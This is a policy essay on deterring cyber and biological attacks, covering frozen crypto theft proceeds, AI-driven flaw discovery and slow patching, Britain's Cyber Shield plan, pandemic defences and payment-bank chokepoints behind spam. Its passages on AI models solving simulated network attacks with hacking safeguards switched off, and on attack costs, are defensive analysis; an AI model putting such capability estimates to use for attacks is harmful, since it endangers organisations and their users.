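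The authorities had more success reaching the money. Within minutes of the theft, the US Secret Service was working with cryptocurrency companies to freeze what they could. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that they eventually froze about $2.7 billion, and that a court allowed the government to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it. On 23 November the US Department of Justice announced steps to forfeit more than $1.1 billion (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Returning money to the victim takes longer. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, less than half of one per cent of the total, as the first major recovery.

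Freezing 43% of the stolen money was impressive for a crime that took minutes, but about $3.6 billion remained unfrozen, far more than the $2 billion that North Korea stole in all of 2025. The thieves had automated their laundering and were moving money to a new digital wallet every 25 seconds. Some trading platforms said they had no way to block anyone's transactions.

North Korea may not bear the loss when somebody freezes stolen funds. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks its hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes the funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then carry the risk of a freeze.

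If Barnhart is right, freezing money now could still reduce what North Korea gains from later thefts. Launderers who expect to lose 43% of what they buy would pay at most 57 cents on the dollar, and less after allowing for their own costs and profit. This would be denial, and it wouldn't require arresting any hackers. But even if launderers paid only 50 cents on the dollar, another theft of this size would bring North Korea more than $3 billion, so freezing stolen money can't replace keeping the thieves out.

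## Defending software when AI makes flaws cheap to find

Thieves get into computers through stolen passwords, careless staff and flaws in software. AI gives defenders the most hope against flaws, because a repair is a shared defence that stops any number of attackers. If AI can cheaply find nearly all the flaws in a program, programmers can in principle repair them all.

For this to work, three things have to go right:

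- A defender finds the flaw before an attacker does.
- Somebody writes a repair, usually called a patch.
- Users install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

Users have to install a patch quickly because its release also helps attackers. Attackers can work backwards from the change to the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Suppose defenders find 90% of flaws first, programmers patch 80% of those in time, and a typical user installs 70% of the patches in time. The user is then protected against about 50% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Finding every flaw first would raise that only to 56%, while installing every patch in time would raise it to 72%.

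A flaw that defenders miss often does no harm, because attackers ignore most flaws. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, cites research that confirmed attacks on 3,769 of 253,912 catalogued flaws, or about 1.5%. But that figure comes largely from years when exploiting a flaw took skilled work. If AI makes that work easier, attackers may exploit many more flaws.

### Finding the flaw first

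On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding software flaws. Davison reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic was expanding the programme.

According to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, the model helped find 271 flaws in Firefox alone, where an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. Attacks that use unknown browser flaws can sell for a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Earlier RAND research found that attacks using unknown flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. If defenders used AI to cut that to six months, a buyer would get about a fourteenth as much use from each attack, and stockpiling them might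 stop being worthwhile.

Finding flaws is also cheap. In a month-long British government pilot, staff from nine public organisations used AI to scan code that the government had already published. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. The teams found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

However, early access may be less useful than it sounds. According to the same government case study, many models slightly behind the best scan code about as well if they are set up properly. An attacker who can't get the newest model may therefore find many of the same flaws with an older one.

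The newest models have a much clearer advantage when they attack a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, and its hardest one, Zero Energy, has fairly strong security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never solved it.

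KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 per successful attack on a simulated network. That network was undefended, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks on real networks. If a security team stopped 19 out of 20 attacks, each success would cost the attacker about $3,400. That is still cheap for a ransomware gang if three in ten victims pay and the typical payment is nearly $60,000.

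Models that anyone can download have trailed the best ones by four to six months. The NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027, although some developers may remove that ability from their models. Defenders with early access therefore probably have a lead of months rather than years, which is plenty of time to find flaws but may not be enough to repair them.

### Thousands of flaws found and hundreds fixed

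Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and the security company VulnCheck has been checking it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, of which 202 had led to a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in November, of which 217 had led to a fix. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months.

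The figure of 217, which also led Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), makes the programme look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without adding to Anthropic's record. Most of the 37,966 were also unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

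Later figures from Anthropic show a higher but still low share of flaws patched. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 flaws, or about one in eight, confirmed as patched. The 18,000 issues in the headline were in Anthropic's own systems. Some of those may have been trivial, but the contrast suggests that flaws get fixed much faster when the company that finds them also controls the software and employs people to repair it. The British pilot also supports this, since the government organisations fixed every critical weakness they found.

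Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic now offers free regular scans to projects that sign up, but VulnCheck objects that this leaves the volunteers to check the results. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe security flaws. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Both figures could be right if many of the curl reports described real bugs that attackers couldn't exploit, but volunteers would still have to read those reports.

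Some of this checking can be automated. In the British pilot, one team passed its findings through six stages of AI agents, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line. Automated checking leaves people with fewer false alarms, though someone still has to decide which real flaws to fix first.

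A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is no more dangerous than an undiscovered one, as long as it stays secret. But attackers would have good reason to steal a list of thousands of unpatched flaws. Disclosure periods also limit how long a flaw stays secret. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. When such a period ends, the finder usually publishes the flaw, which puts pressure on a company that has been ignoring it. But if the maintainer is a volunteer with 50 other reports to read, publication may give attackers a flaw that has no patch.

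VulnCheck also treats the small number of known attacks as evidence that the programme's findings are underwhelming. It knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws that the public catalogue credits Anthropic with finding. But a very successful programme could produce the same figure, because nobody will record an attack on a flaw that defenders patch before any attacker discovers it.

### The days after a patch

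Assured (2025) quotes an NCSC assessment that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. This matters because users install patches gradually.

Suppose attackers need five days to turn a patch into an attack, and half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch every ten days. When the attacks begin, 71% of machines are still vulnerable. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, 93% are still vulnerable. To get that back down to 71%, users would have to install patches five times as fast. To get it down to 10%, half of the remaining machines would have to install the patch about every seven hours.

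The advice in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, is consistent with this arithmetic. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours rather than days.

Many organisations are nowhere near that. Even hackers linked to states often get in through flaws that already have patches, according to the NCSC's annual review, as summarised in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A hacker who can rely on slow patching doesn't need AI to find new flaws.

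There are also far more patches to install. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the programmers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in the previous month. Every patch protects those who install it, but it can put everyone else at greater risk by drawing attention to a flaw that attackers might never have found.

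By early November, experts hadn't seen attacks rise along with the number of patches. The patches may be working, or attackers may not have caught up yet. The Hyundai and Kia thefts are a reason for caution, because the cars were easy to steal for years before thousands of amateurs learned how.

Aybars Tuncdogan, who wrote the RUSI commentary, expects most of the danger to come before defenders adapt. He compares the new models to the easy-to-use hacking tools of the 2000s, which also caused alarm until security teams started using them to test their own systems. The comparison is encouraging for a company with a security team, but an organisation that never adopts the tools remains in danger.

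### Why organisations patch slowly

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the rest of Chismon's argument. An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. A defender often has no clear sign of success. Mistakes also do defenders more harm, because they work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business they are trying to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Some board members, he says, would see little difference between an attack and a botched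 defence that causes the same outage.

A better AI model doesn't do some of the work that slows defenders down. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to switch systems off for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

Testing patches before installing them made more sense when attackers were slow. Suppose that installing a patch immediately carries a 1% risk of an outage costing £100,000, and a week of testing cuts the risk to 0.1%. Testing then saves £900 on average. If a break-in would cost £1 million, the wait is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.09%. If AI raises that chance to 1%, the expected loss from waiting is £10,000, so the company should install the patch at once and accept an occasional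 outage.

The manager deciding whether to patch may still prefer to wait. If the patch causes an outage, everyone knows who approved it, whereas people can blame a break-in on the hackers. A company that wants faster patching may have to promise not to punish staff for reasonable decisions that go wrong.

Chismon's argument applies better to running a network than to repairing code. A programmer can test whether a repaired program still works and whether the old attack now fails, which gives an AI agent a fairly clear signal of whether the repair succeeded. Attackers also have organisational problems, since ransomware gangs need partners who trust them and thieves need someone to launder the money. But these mostly arise after the break-in, so they don't slow it down.

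The NCSC's annual review is more optimistic about the long run. It predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. This is compatible with Chismon's view, because owning a network gives a defender an advantage only if someone in the organisation has permission to change it.

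Chismon suggests that organisations start by automating low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and judge riskier ones partly by how many systems they affect and how easily someone could undo a mistake. By that standard, a company might let an agent quarantine one laptop but not redesign the firewall.

### Cyber Shield

The British government hopes to speed up defence with Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of agents working inside important organisations, with a "red" agent that would look for weaknesses and a "blue" one that would defend against attacks. The organisations would keep control of the agents on their own systems.

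Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the NCSC thinks the system needs agents that are reliable enough to make large changes safely and have a secure way to cooperate across organisations. The agents would find and repair flaws, warn one another about threats and scan important British networks from outside. They would also apply some protections nationally, such as blocking a known malicious website.

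Blocking a website nationally is a good shared defence because it can protect a small shop that has never heard of Cyber Shield. Automatic repair would do even more to reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws, but the fully autonomous form that the plan requires doesn't exist yet. The NCSC gave no timetable in July. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that Anne Keast-Butler, head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, wants the national system working within five years. Downloadable models with strong hacking abilities will probably arrive several years before that.

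According to Martin's article on the annual review, the first phase will cost £60 million and concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Starting there is probably right, since blocking is easier to undo than a change to the software. But detection, unlike a patch, has to keep up as attackers improve, and agents that share one platform could all miss the same attacks.

A further £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to look for weaknesses across the economy. Model fees are unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the government pilot spent about £1,400 per organisation, and at that rate scanning the code of 10,000 organisations would cost about £14 million. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Computer Weekly what would happen to the findings. If nobody has time to act on them, national scanning will mostly add to the list of unfixed flaws.

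Michael Jepson, who tests companies' security at CybaVerse, doubts that software flaws are the main problem. He often finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, and thinks an AI agent wouldn't flag many of these. He may be underestimating the agents on configuration, which software can check, but patching software won't stop an attacker who has the password. Chismon accepts that automated defence isn't yet reliable enough to depend on, and advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way until it is.

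### Who is left exposed

Small organisations are a worry because many have nobody whose job is security. In an assessment quoted by Whitehouse, the City of London Police say they think criminals target small and medium-sized firms because they spend less on security and are weak links in supply chains. These firms made up 175 reports, or 54% of the total. But nearly all businesses are small or medium-sized, so the average large firm appears in the reports much more often than the average smaller one, though small firms may report a smaller share of the attacks they suffer.

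A small firm can get most of the benefit of patching without any expertise if its software updates itself. Owners of old equipment have a harder problem, because the manufacturer may have stopped writing patches. Horne complained that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, partly by keeping such equipment running. Anthropic's free scans don't help unmaintained open-source software much, because there is nobody to sign the project up or fix what the scans find.

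Denial can still work when there is no patch. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC wants organisations to take old systems off the internet if they can't patch or monitor them. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* recommends connecting as few systems as possible, and tells organisations to assume that someone will break in anyway. A factory can often keep an old machine running on a network cut off from the internet. This works against any number of hackers on the internet, but it doesn't help a machine that has to be online to do its job.

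If a bakery with an old computer loses its accounts to a hacker, the bakery suffers most of the harm. The harm spreads to other people when they trust the bakery's computer, use the same software or can be attacked from it.

| What is exposed | Usual failure | Who else is at risk | What can still protect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small supplier | Nobody installs the patch | Customers whose networks it can enter | Limits on what the supplier can reach |
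| Old equipment | Nobody writes a patch | People whom hackers attack from it | Disconnecting or replacing it |
| Unmaintained software | Nobody checks reports or writes a patch | Users of every product that contains it | Someone else taking over the code |

Suppose a large company has 200 small suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a serious break-in during a year. The chance that at least one of them has a break-in is 87%. If every supplier can log in to the company's network, patching its own software well does little to protect the company from that risk. If the company limits access to the 20 suppliers that need it, the chance that an attacker gets in this way falls to 18%. So whether denial fails for everyone connected to a weak organisation depends largely on what the connection allows.

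Large companies can also demand better security from their suppliers. The British government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, announced in the *Security Minister's speech to CyberUK 2026* (2026), asks major organisations to require suppliers to obtain Cyber Essentials, a certificate covering basic protections. Small firms that ignore government advice may act when their biggest customer requires it. But the pledge is voluntary, and the cost of complying could drive some small suppliers out of the market.

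Nobody has the same leverage over the owner of an old home router. Whitehouse reported more attacks on flaws in routers in September 2026. Hackers can use a hijacked router to attack somebody else without the owner noticing, so the owner has little reason to replace it. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. That would give manufacturers that are still in business a reason to keep writing patches.

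## Biological attacks: blocking the harm or threatening the attacker

A software company can send a repair to all its customers in a day, but protecting people from a new disease takes months, and the disease keeps spreading in the meantime. An attacker who could start a pandemic would need to succeed only once. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million or more reported deaths and about $13.8 trillion in lost output.

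Biological attacks are therefore hard to deter by denial, and they are also hard to deter by punishment. Most new diseases come from nature, so investigators first have to establish that an attack happened. If one new outbreak in 20 is deliberate, and a suspicious pattern appears in half of the deliberate outbreaks and 5% of the natural ones, an outbreak with the pattern is only about 34% likely to be an attack. A government that retaliates only when it is more than 80% sure of an attack would do nothing, and it would not yet have tried to identify the attacker.

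Real investigations have taken years. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and the American authorities didn't attribute them until 2008. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute.

The risk of contagion discourages attackers, because an outbreak in a rival's capital can soon reach the attacker's own country. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think this risk, along with the disgrace of using such weapons, largely explains why states able to use them have held back.

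Small groups may feel less restrained, and more of them may soon have the means. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt (2022) predicted that tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic within a decade if trends continued. He thought nobody had yet published the knowledge they would need. AI may give more people the ability sooner. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain biological or chemical weapons. But the need for hands-on laboratory skill remains a serious barrier. Biological weapons also have no business model like ransomware's, which leaves far fewer people with a reason to want them.

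### What each defence does and what it costs

Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wants governments to delay attackers, detect outbreaks early and prevent nearly all infections. His proposals for delay include screening DNA orders and a treaty against experiments that identify viruses able to cause pandemics. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also combine prevention, detection and recovery, and they present "deterrence by resilience" as an alternative to both denial and punishment. But they define denial as stopping an adversary from getting a weapon or achieving its objectives. This section treats resilience as a form of denial because it stops an adversary from achieving its objectives.

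Defences against a contagious disease can work much better together than separately. Suppose each person who catches a disease infects three others. Cleaner air that halves transmission would reduce that number to 1.5, and protective equipment that cuts transmission by 40% would reduce it to 1.8, so the outbreak would still grow with either defence alone. With both, the number falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. An attacker who infected 100 people would then cause about 1,000 cases in total, and ten such attackers would cause about 10,000, which would be terrible but not a pandemic.

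Even a defence that falls short of this threshold slows an outbreak. Halving transmission leaves about a thousand times fewer new cases after ten rounds of infection than doing nothing. But the threshold is much harder to reach for very contagious diseases. If each case infects 15 others, about as many as with measles, defences have to block more than 93% of transmission.

**Early detection** reduces the harm from a disease by letting the response start sooner, though it doesn't stop anyone from releasing one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the virus showed up in sewage four to seven days before clinical cases surged. If infections double every three days, a response that starts four to seven days later begins when two and a half to five times as many people have caught the disease. Early samples also help investigators work out where a disease came from, so detection supports punishment too.

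The American government invested about $500 million in sewage monitoring between 2021 and 2024. The system covered about 47% of the population, at roughly $3 per person covered, but mostly tested for known diseases. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in sewage samples and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, so that the system could find a disease nobody had seen before. He estimates that doing this at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year.

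A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. South Korea and the United States both detected their first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. By mid-February, South Korea was running about 20,000 tests a day. American laboratories had the same technology, but until late February they needed emergency authorisation to use their own tests on patients.

**Clean indoor air** lowers *s*, the attacker's chance of success, by making an outbreak less likely to spread. It works even if nobody realises there has been an attack. Better ventilation helps, but Esvelt has higher hopes for a kind of light that kills viruses and bacteria without getting through the outer layer of human skin or eyes. When he wrote, nobody had tested how far it reduced transmission between people, and safety bodies wanted more evidence before relaxing their limits on exposure. He thought existing lamps alone would probably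 not contain a new disease as contagious as measles, since people talking face to face would still infect each other.

The lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres at 2022 prices. Esvelt expects employers to pay for them, because common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. But if ten people work in that space, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker, so they would have to prevent at least half of those losses to break even. That is unlikely, because many people catch infections at home. His argument depends on lamps becoming much cheaper, and he says the most promising kind needed to become at least 50 times more efficient.

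**Protective equipment** mainly helps keep society running. If the people who supply food, water and power stay at work, an outbreak can't cause the wider collapse that some attackers want. Esvelt estimates that someone sharing a small room with measles patients might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A good powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask, would cut that to one to six. He wants equipment that protects even better and is comfortable enough to wear all day, because workers who don't trust their equipment will stay at home.

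He estimates that a stockpile for essential workers, about a seventh of the population, would cost less than $300 per person. For the United States, that would be up to about $15 billion if "per person" means per essential worker, or up to about $100 billion if it means per resident. A government has to buy the equipment before it knows whether anyone will attack, and replace it as it ages.

Fast vaccines can make a known disease a poor weapon. Esvelt notes that the United States has advertised its stockpile of 300 million smallpox vaccine doses, partly to discourage attackers. Against a new disease, vaccines usually arrive too late to stop the first wave. Governments aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a virus's genome, but the omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those in Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced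 it.

This makes the other defences more valuable. If a thousand people have a disease and the number doubles every three days, most of a country could catch it well before day 100. If cleaner air and protective equipment slow the doubling time to 15 days, about 100,000 people will have caught it by then, and a vaccine could still protect nearly everyone. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, also combines medical research with protective equipment and healthier buildings. But the factories, trial networks and trained staff needed for vaccines require money every year, even when idle.

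Clean air is the most attractive of the four defences if the price falls, because it would reduce ordinary colds and flu even if no attack ever came. Attackers can't tell whether many defences work, but if offices with the lamps had visibly less flu every winter, everyone would have evidence that the lamps worked, and the government wouldn't need to reveal any secrets.

### BioWatch

BioWatch, the American network of air samplers, has run since 2003 but has given little protection. It has about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, mostly outdoors. Staff take the samples to laboratories, which test them for the genetic signatures of particular agents. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that after a collector captures an agent, it can take 12 to 36 hours to decide whether the public is in danger. The tests may also miss an agent they weren't designed to find.

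BioWatch played no part in detecting Covid-19, the largest biological emergency in a century. It wasn't designed to detect a disease spreading from person to person, so this doesn't prove that it would miss the attacks it was built for. But the government had spent its money on a system that covered only a narrow threat.

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. Suppose a network has 600 collectors that each produce one sample a day, and the test wrongly flags one sample in 100,000. That makes about two false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in 50 years, officials will see about 110 false alarms for every real one, and they may hesitate to act on a real alarm.

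The threat is so large that almost any biological defence looks worth its cost. Esvelt guesses that once somebody publicly identifies a virus able to cause a pandemic, the chance of a deliberate release would be at least 1% a year. If a pandemic costs $13.8 trillion, that is an expected loss of $138 billion a year, and a $1 billion detection system would be worth having if it reduced the loss by about 0.7%. The same calculation would justify BioWatch if anyone could show that it reduced the risk even slightly. Officials therefore need evidence that a defence works, however large the danger.

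In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that defences against biological weapons are generally weak, so relying mainly on denial might encourage states and terrorist groups to seek such weapons. She would rather persuade them that the weapons are more trouble than they are worth. Her objection is a good reason not to advertise a defence like BioWatch, but it applies much less to one that has visibly reduced ordinary disease.

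Governments also have to maintain defences through years without an attack, because a patient attacker can wait until the defences weaken. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health. Of this, $8.9 billion came from grants that pay for disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing. A court ordered the department to restore the money to 23 states while their lawsuit continues, but much of the money for other states hasn't been restored.

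### The case for imposing costs

Researchers at the US National Defense University think denial isn't enough. *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), from the university's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, describes how a weapons programme can hide inside legitimate science and how hard it can be to identify the culprit. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the project that produced it. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue that American denial has concentrated on vaccines, monitoring and managing the consequences, which mostly help after an attack has begun. DiEuliis also co-wrote the framework.

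DiEuliis and Giordano give two main reasons for going beyond defences alone. Detection can miss a new agent, and medical countermeasures take time to make and distribute, so an attacker can do a lot of damage before they are available. The ability to make weapons is also spreading to smaller states, groups and skilled individuals. DiEuliis and Giordano expect the number and variety of threats to exceed what defences alone can handle.

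That objection is strong against defences that work against one agent at a time, because a government may need ten times as many vaccines if the list of possible agents grows from 10 to 100. It is much weaker against clean air and respirators, which work against almost anything people breathe in, however many attackers there are. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because DiEuliis and Giordano are criticising the defences the United States has mostly bought, and Esvelt, who also complains that American plans spend too much on medicine, is asking for different ones.

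DiEuliis and Giordano want to add disruption, which interferes with a weapons programme, and "diminishment", which gradually reduces an adversary's ability to run one. They also want credible diplomatic, economic or military responses to an attack. The table compares how well their arguments and remedies apply to states and to small groups.

| Argument or remedy | State programme | Small group or individual |
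|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and detection may come too late | Applies | Applies |
| Capability is spreading | Applies to smaller states | Applies strongly |
| Sanctions, visa limits and investment screening | Can make a programme slower and dearer | Little to aim at |
| Controls on equipment and materials | Can slow a programme | Can stop an attack if a supplier notices |
| Retaliation after attribution | Can deter if the state expects exposure | Works only if somebody can find them and they mind |

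The spread of capability is mainly a problem of small groups, but most remedies work best on states. For example, governments can't use sanctions on a biotechnology industry to punish a person working alone. Controls on materials do work against small groups, but they work by making an attack harder to carry out, which is denial rather than punishment. DiEuliis and Giordano also warn that disruption can drive weapons work further underground or hinder useful research.

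*Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* (Giordano, 2026) is mostly about powerful states. Giordano starts with China's spending on the life sciences, about $32 billion a year, and mentions small groups and individuals as a complication. He is also less opposed to denial than the dispute suggests, since he concludes by calling for both defensive resilience and the ability to identify and punish attackers.

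Punishment makes more sense against states partly because there are few suspects. A study cited in the NTI collection found that 23 countries had, or probably had, biological weapons programmes at some point since 1915. In the same collection, Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend limiting what small groups can do and changing what states want to do. Treating the two differently fits the evidence better than a single policy for both.

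Attribution is improving, which should help deter states. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 82% of a set of engineered DNA sequences. But such systems can identify only laboratories whose work is in their data, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are mostly missing.

Promising retaliation in advance is riskier in biology than in Baliga and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, where the best possible commitment reduces every attacker's aggression. Esvelt warns that a third party could exploit such a promise by framing someone else for an attack. A small group that wants a war between two nuclear powers might be able to start one this way. He recommends advertising the ability to identify attackers instead.

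Punishment can also apply to people who never meant to attack anyone. Esvelt proposes making researchers and their institutions liable if they publish something that allows a catastrophe, with a threshold of perhaps ten million deaths, and requiring them to carry insurance. No laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, but insurers would have to estimate the risk beforehand and charge for it.

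### What the attacker wants

Whether denial or punishment works better depends a good deal on what the attacker hopes to achieve.

A government might want a specific result, such as weakening a rival's army. If it values that result at 100 and puts the chance of success at 50%, its expected gain is 50. If there is an 80% chance that the disease reaches its own people, causing a loss of 80, its expected loss is 64. Because the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, the government has reason to hold back even if it is sure that nobody would ever identify it. Defences in the rival country strengthen that reason, because they reduce the expected gain while leaving the government's own people just as exposed. In the NTI collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that the most transmissible agents are useless as weapons because of this danger to the attacker's own people.

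This restraint is weaker for agents that don't spread between people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry that AI could also help states design weapons that are easier to control and harder to trace. The threat of punishment then matters more, and a state has plenty to lose. Denial can also fail completely. An attack on crops could cause great economic damage, and neither respirators nor clean indoor air would prevent it.

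An attacker who wants attention is harder to deter by denial. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others, but the clean-up cost billions of dollars. Better defences can reduce deaths without much reducing news coverage, and even a failed attack may frighten millions of people. Calm and accurate public information might reduce the attacker's gain more than another medical stockpile would.

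Punishment is more likely to deter attackers who seek publicity, because a group that claims responsibility is much easier for the government to identify. Such a group may still not fear punishment, and an attacker who wants publicity for the attack but not for himself can stay silent. Neither denial nor punishment reliably deters publicity seekers, although their attacks are likely to do much less harm than a pandemic.

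Attackers who want as many deaths as possible are the most dangerous, and the threat of punishment will probably deter them least. Retaliation might even add to the deaths they want. Esvelt thinks the only way to deter such attackers is to convince them that every available method will fail.

Defences can deter a biological attack without preventing every death. Suppose an attacker expects a disease to kill 100,000 people and a conventional attack to kill 20. If defences cut the first figure to 10, he has a reason to choose the conventional attack instead. This displacement would still leave about 20 people dead, but that is far fewer than the disease would have killed without the defences.

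An attacker who doesn't know about the defences, or doesn't believe in them, may still release the disease, but the defences will save most of the people he hoped to kill.

Defences that could block the harm from biological attacks at scale don't exist yet. Until they do, Esvelt wants intelligence agencies to watch for contact between groups that welcome mass death and people with the skills to cause it. This kind of disruption depends on finding attackers before they act, which is hardest when they work alone.

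## Acting on the few suppliers that many attackers share

A lone attacker may be almost impossible to find, but he usually has to buy things from companies that are easy to locate. A chokepoint is one of the few firms that supply something many attackers need. Banks that take card payments for online fraudsters and companies that make DNA to order can both be chokepoints. These firms have addresses, licences and honest customers, so punishment can deter them even when it wouldn't deter the attackers.

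Acting on a shared supplier uses punishment first and then denial. A government threatens to punish the supplier, the supplier starts refusing suspicious customers, and attackers become less likely to succeed. A ban on paying ransoms works in a similar way.

Suppliers are often easy to deter because so little of their income comes from attackers. Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 million a year, including $50,000 from customers it should have refused, and checking its customers would cost $100,000. It gains $150,000 by not checking. If a regulator can shut it down for a year, a 1.5% chance of being shut down cancels the gain.

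The amount of enforcement work then depends on the number of suppliers, not the number of attackers, so enforcement swamping is much less of a danger. An inspector who places ten test orders a year with each of 20 suppliers places 200 orders, whether there are a hundred attackers or a million. A supplier that wrongly accepts one in five bad orders has an 89% chance of failing at least one of its ten tests.

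### The banks behind spam

In the most detailed study of a chokepoint, *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into money. They collected nearly a billion web addresses, mostly from spam, over three months in 2010 and picked out the sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They also made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the payments.

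The 76 purchases with payment records went through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, measured by the amount of spam advertising them.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but spammers could replace them easily. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a new name could cost less than a dollar, and web hosting started at about $30 a month. A new bank account, however, took days or weeks to arrange, and payment companies held back part of a risky shop's income in case of trouble. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank.

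Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressing the foreign banks directly would work fast enough, partly because selling these goods may have been legal in the banks' own countries. They suggested that American card-issuing banks should refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than a spammer could open a new account.

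Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks wouldn't necessarily end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The 95% figure also covers only three kinds of goods. It doesn't cover spam that steals passwords, for example, because the victim doesn't buy anything.

### What pressure on the banks achieved

Companies whose brands the spammers abused soon tried something similar. They or their investigators bought goods from a shop, identified the account that took the payment, and complained to the card network. According to Krebs on Security (2012), Visa and Mastercard then warned the shop's bank that it could face fines.

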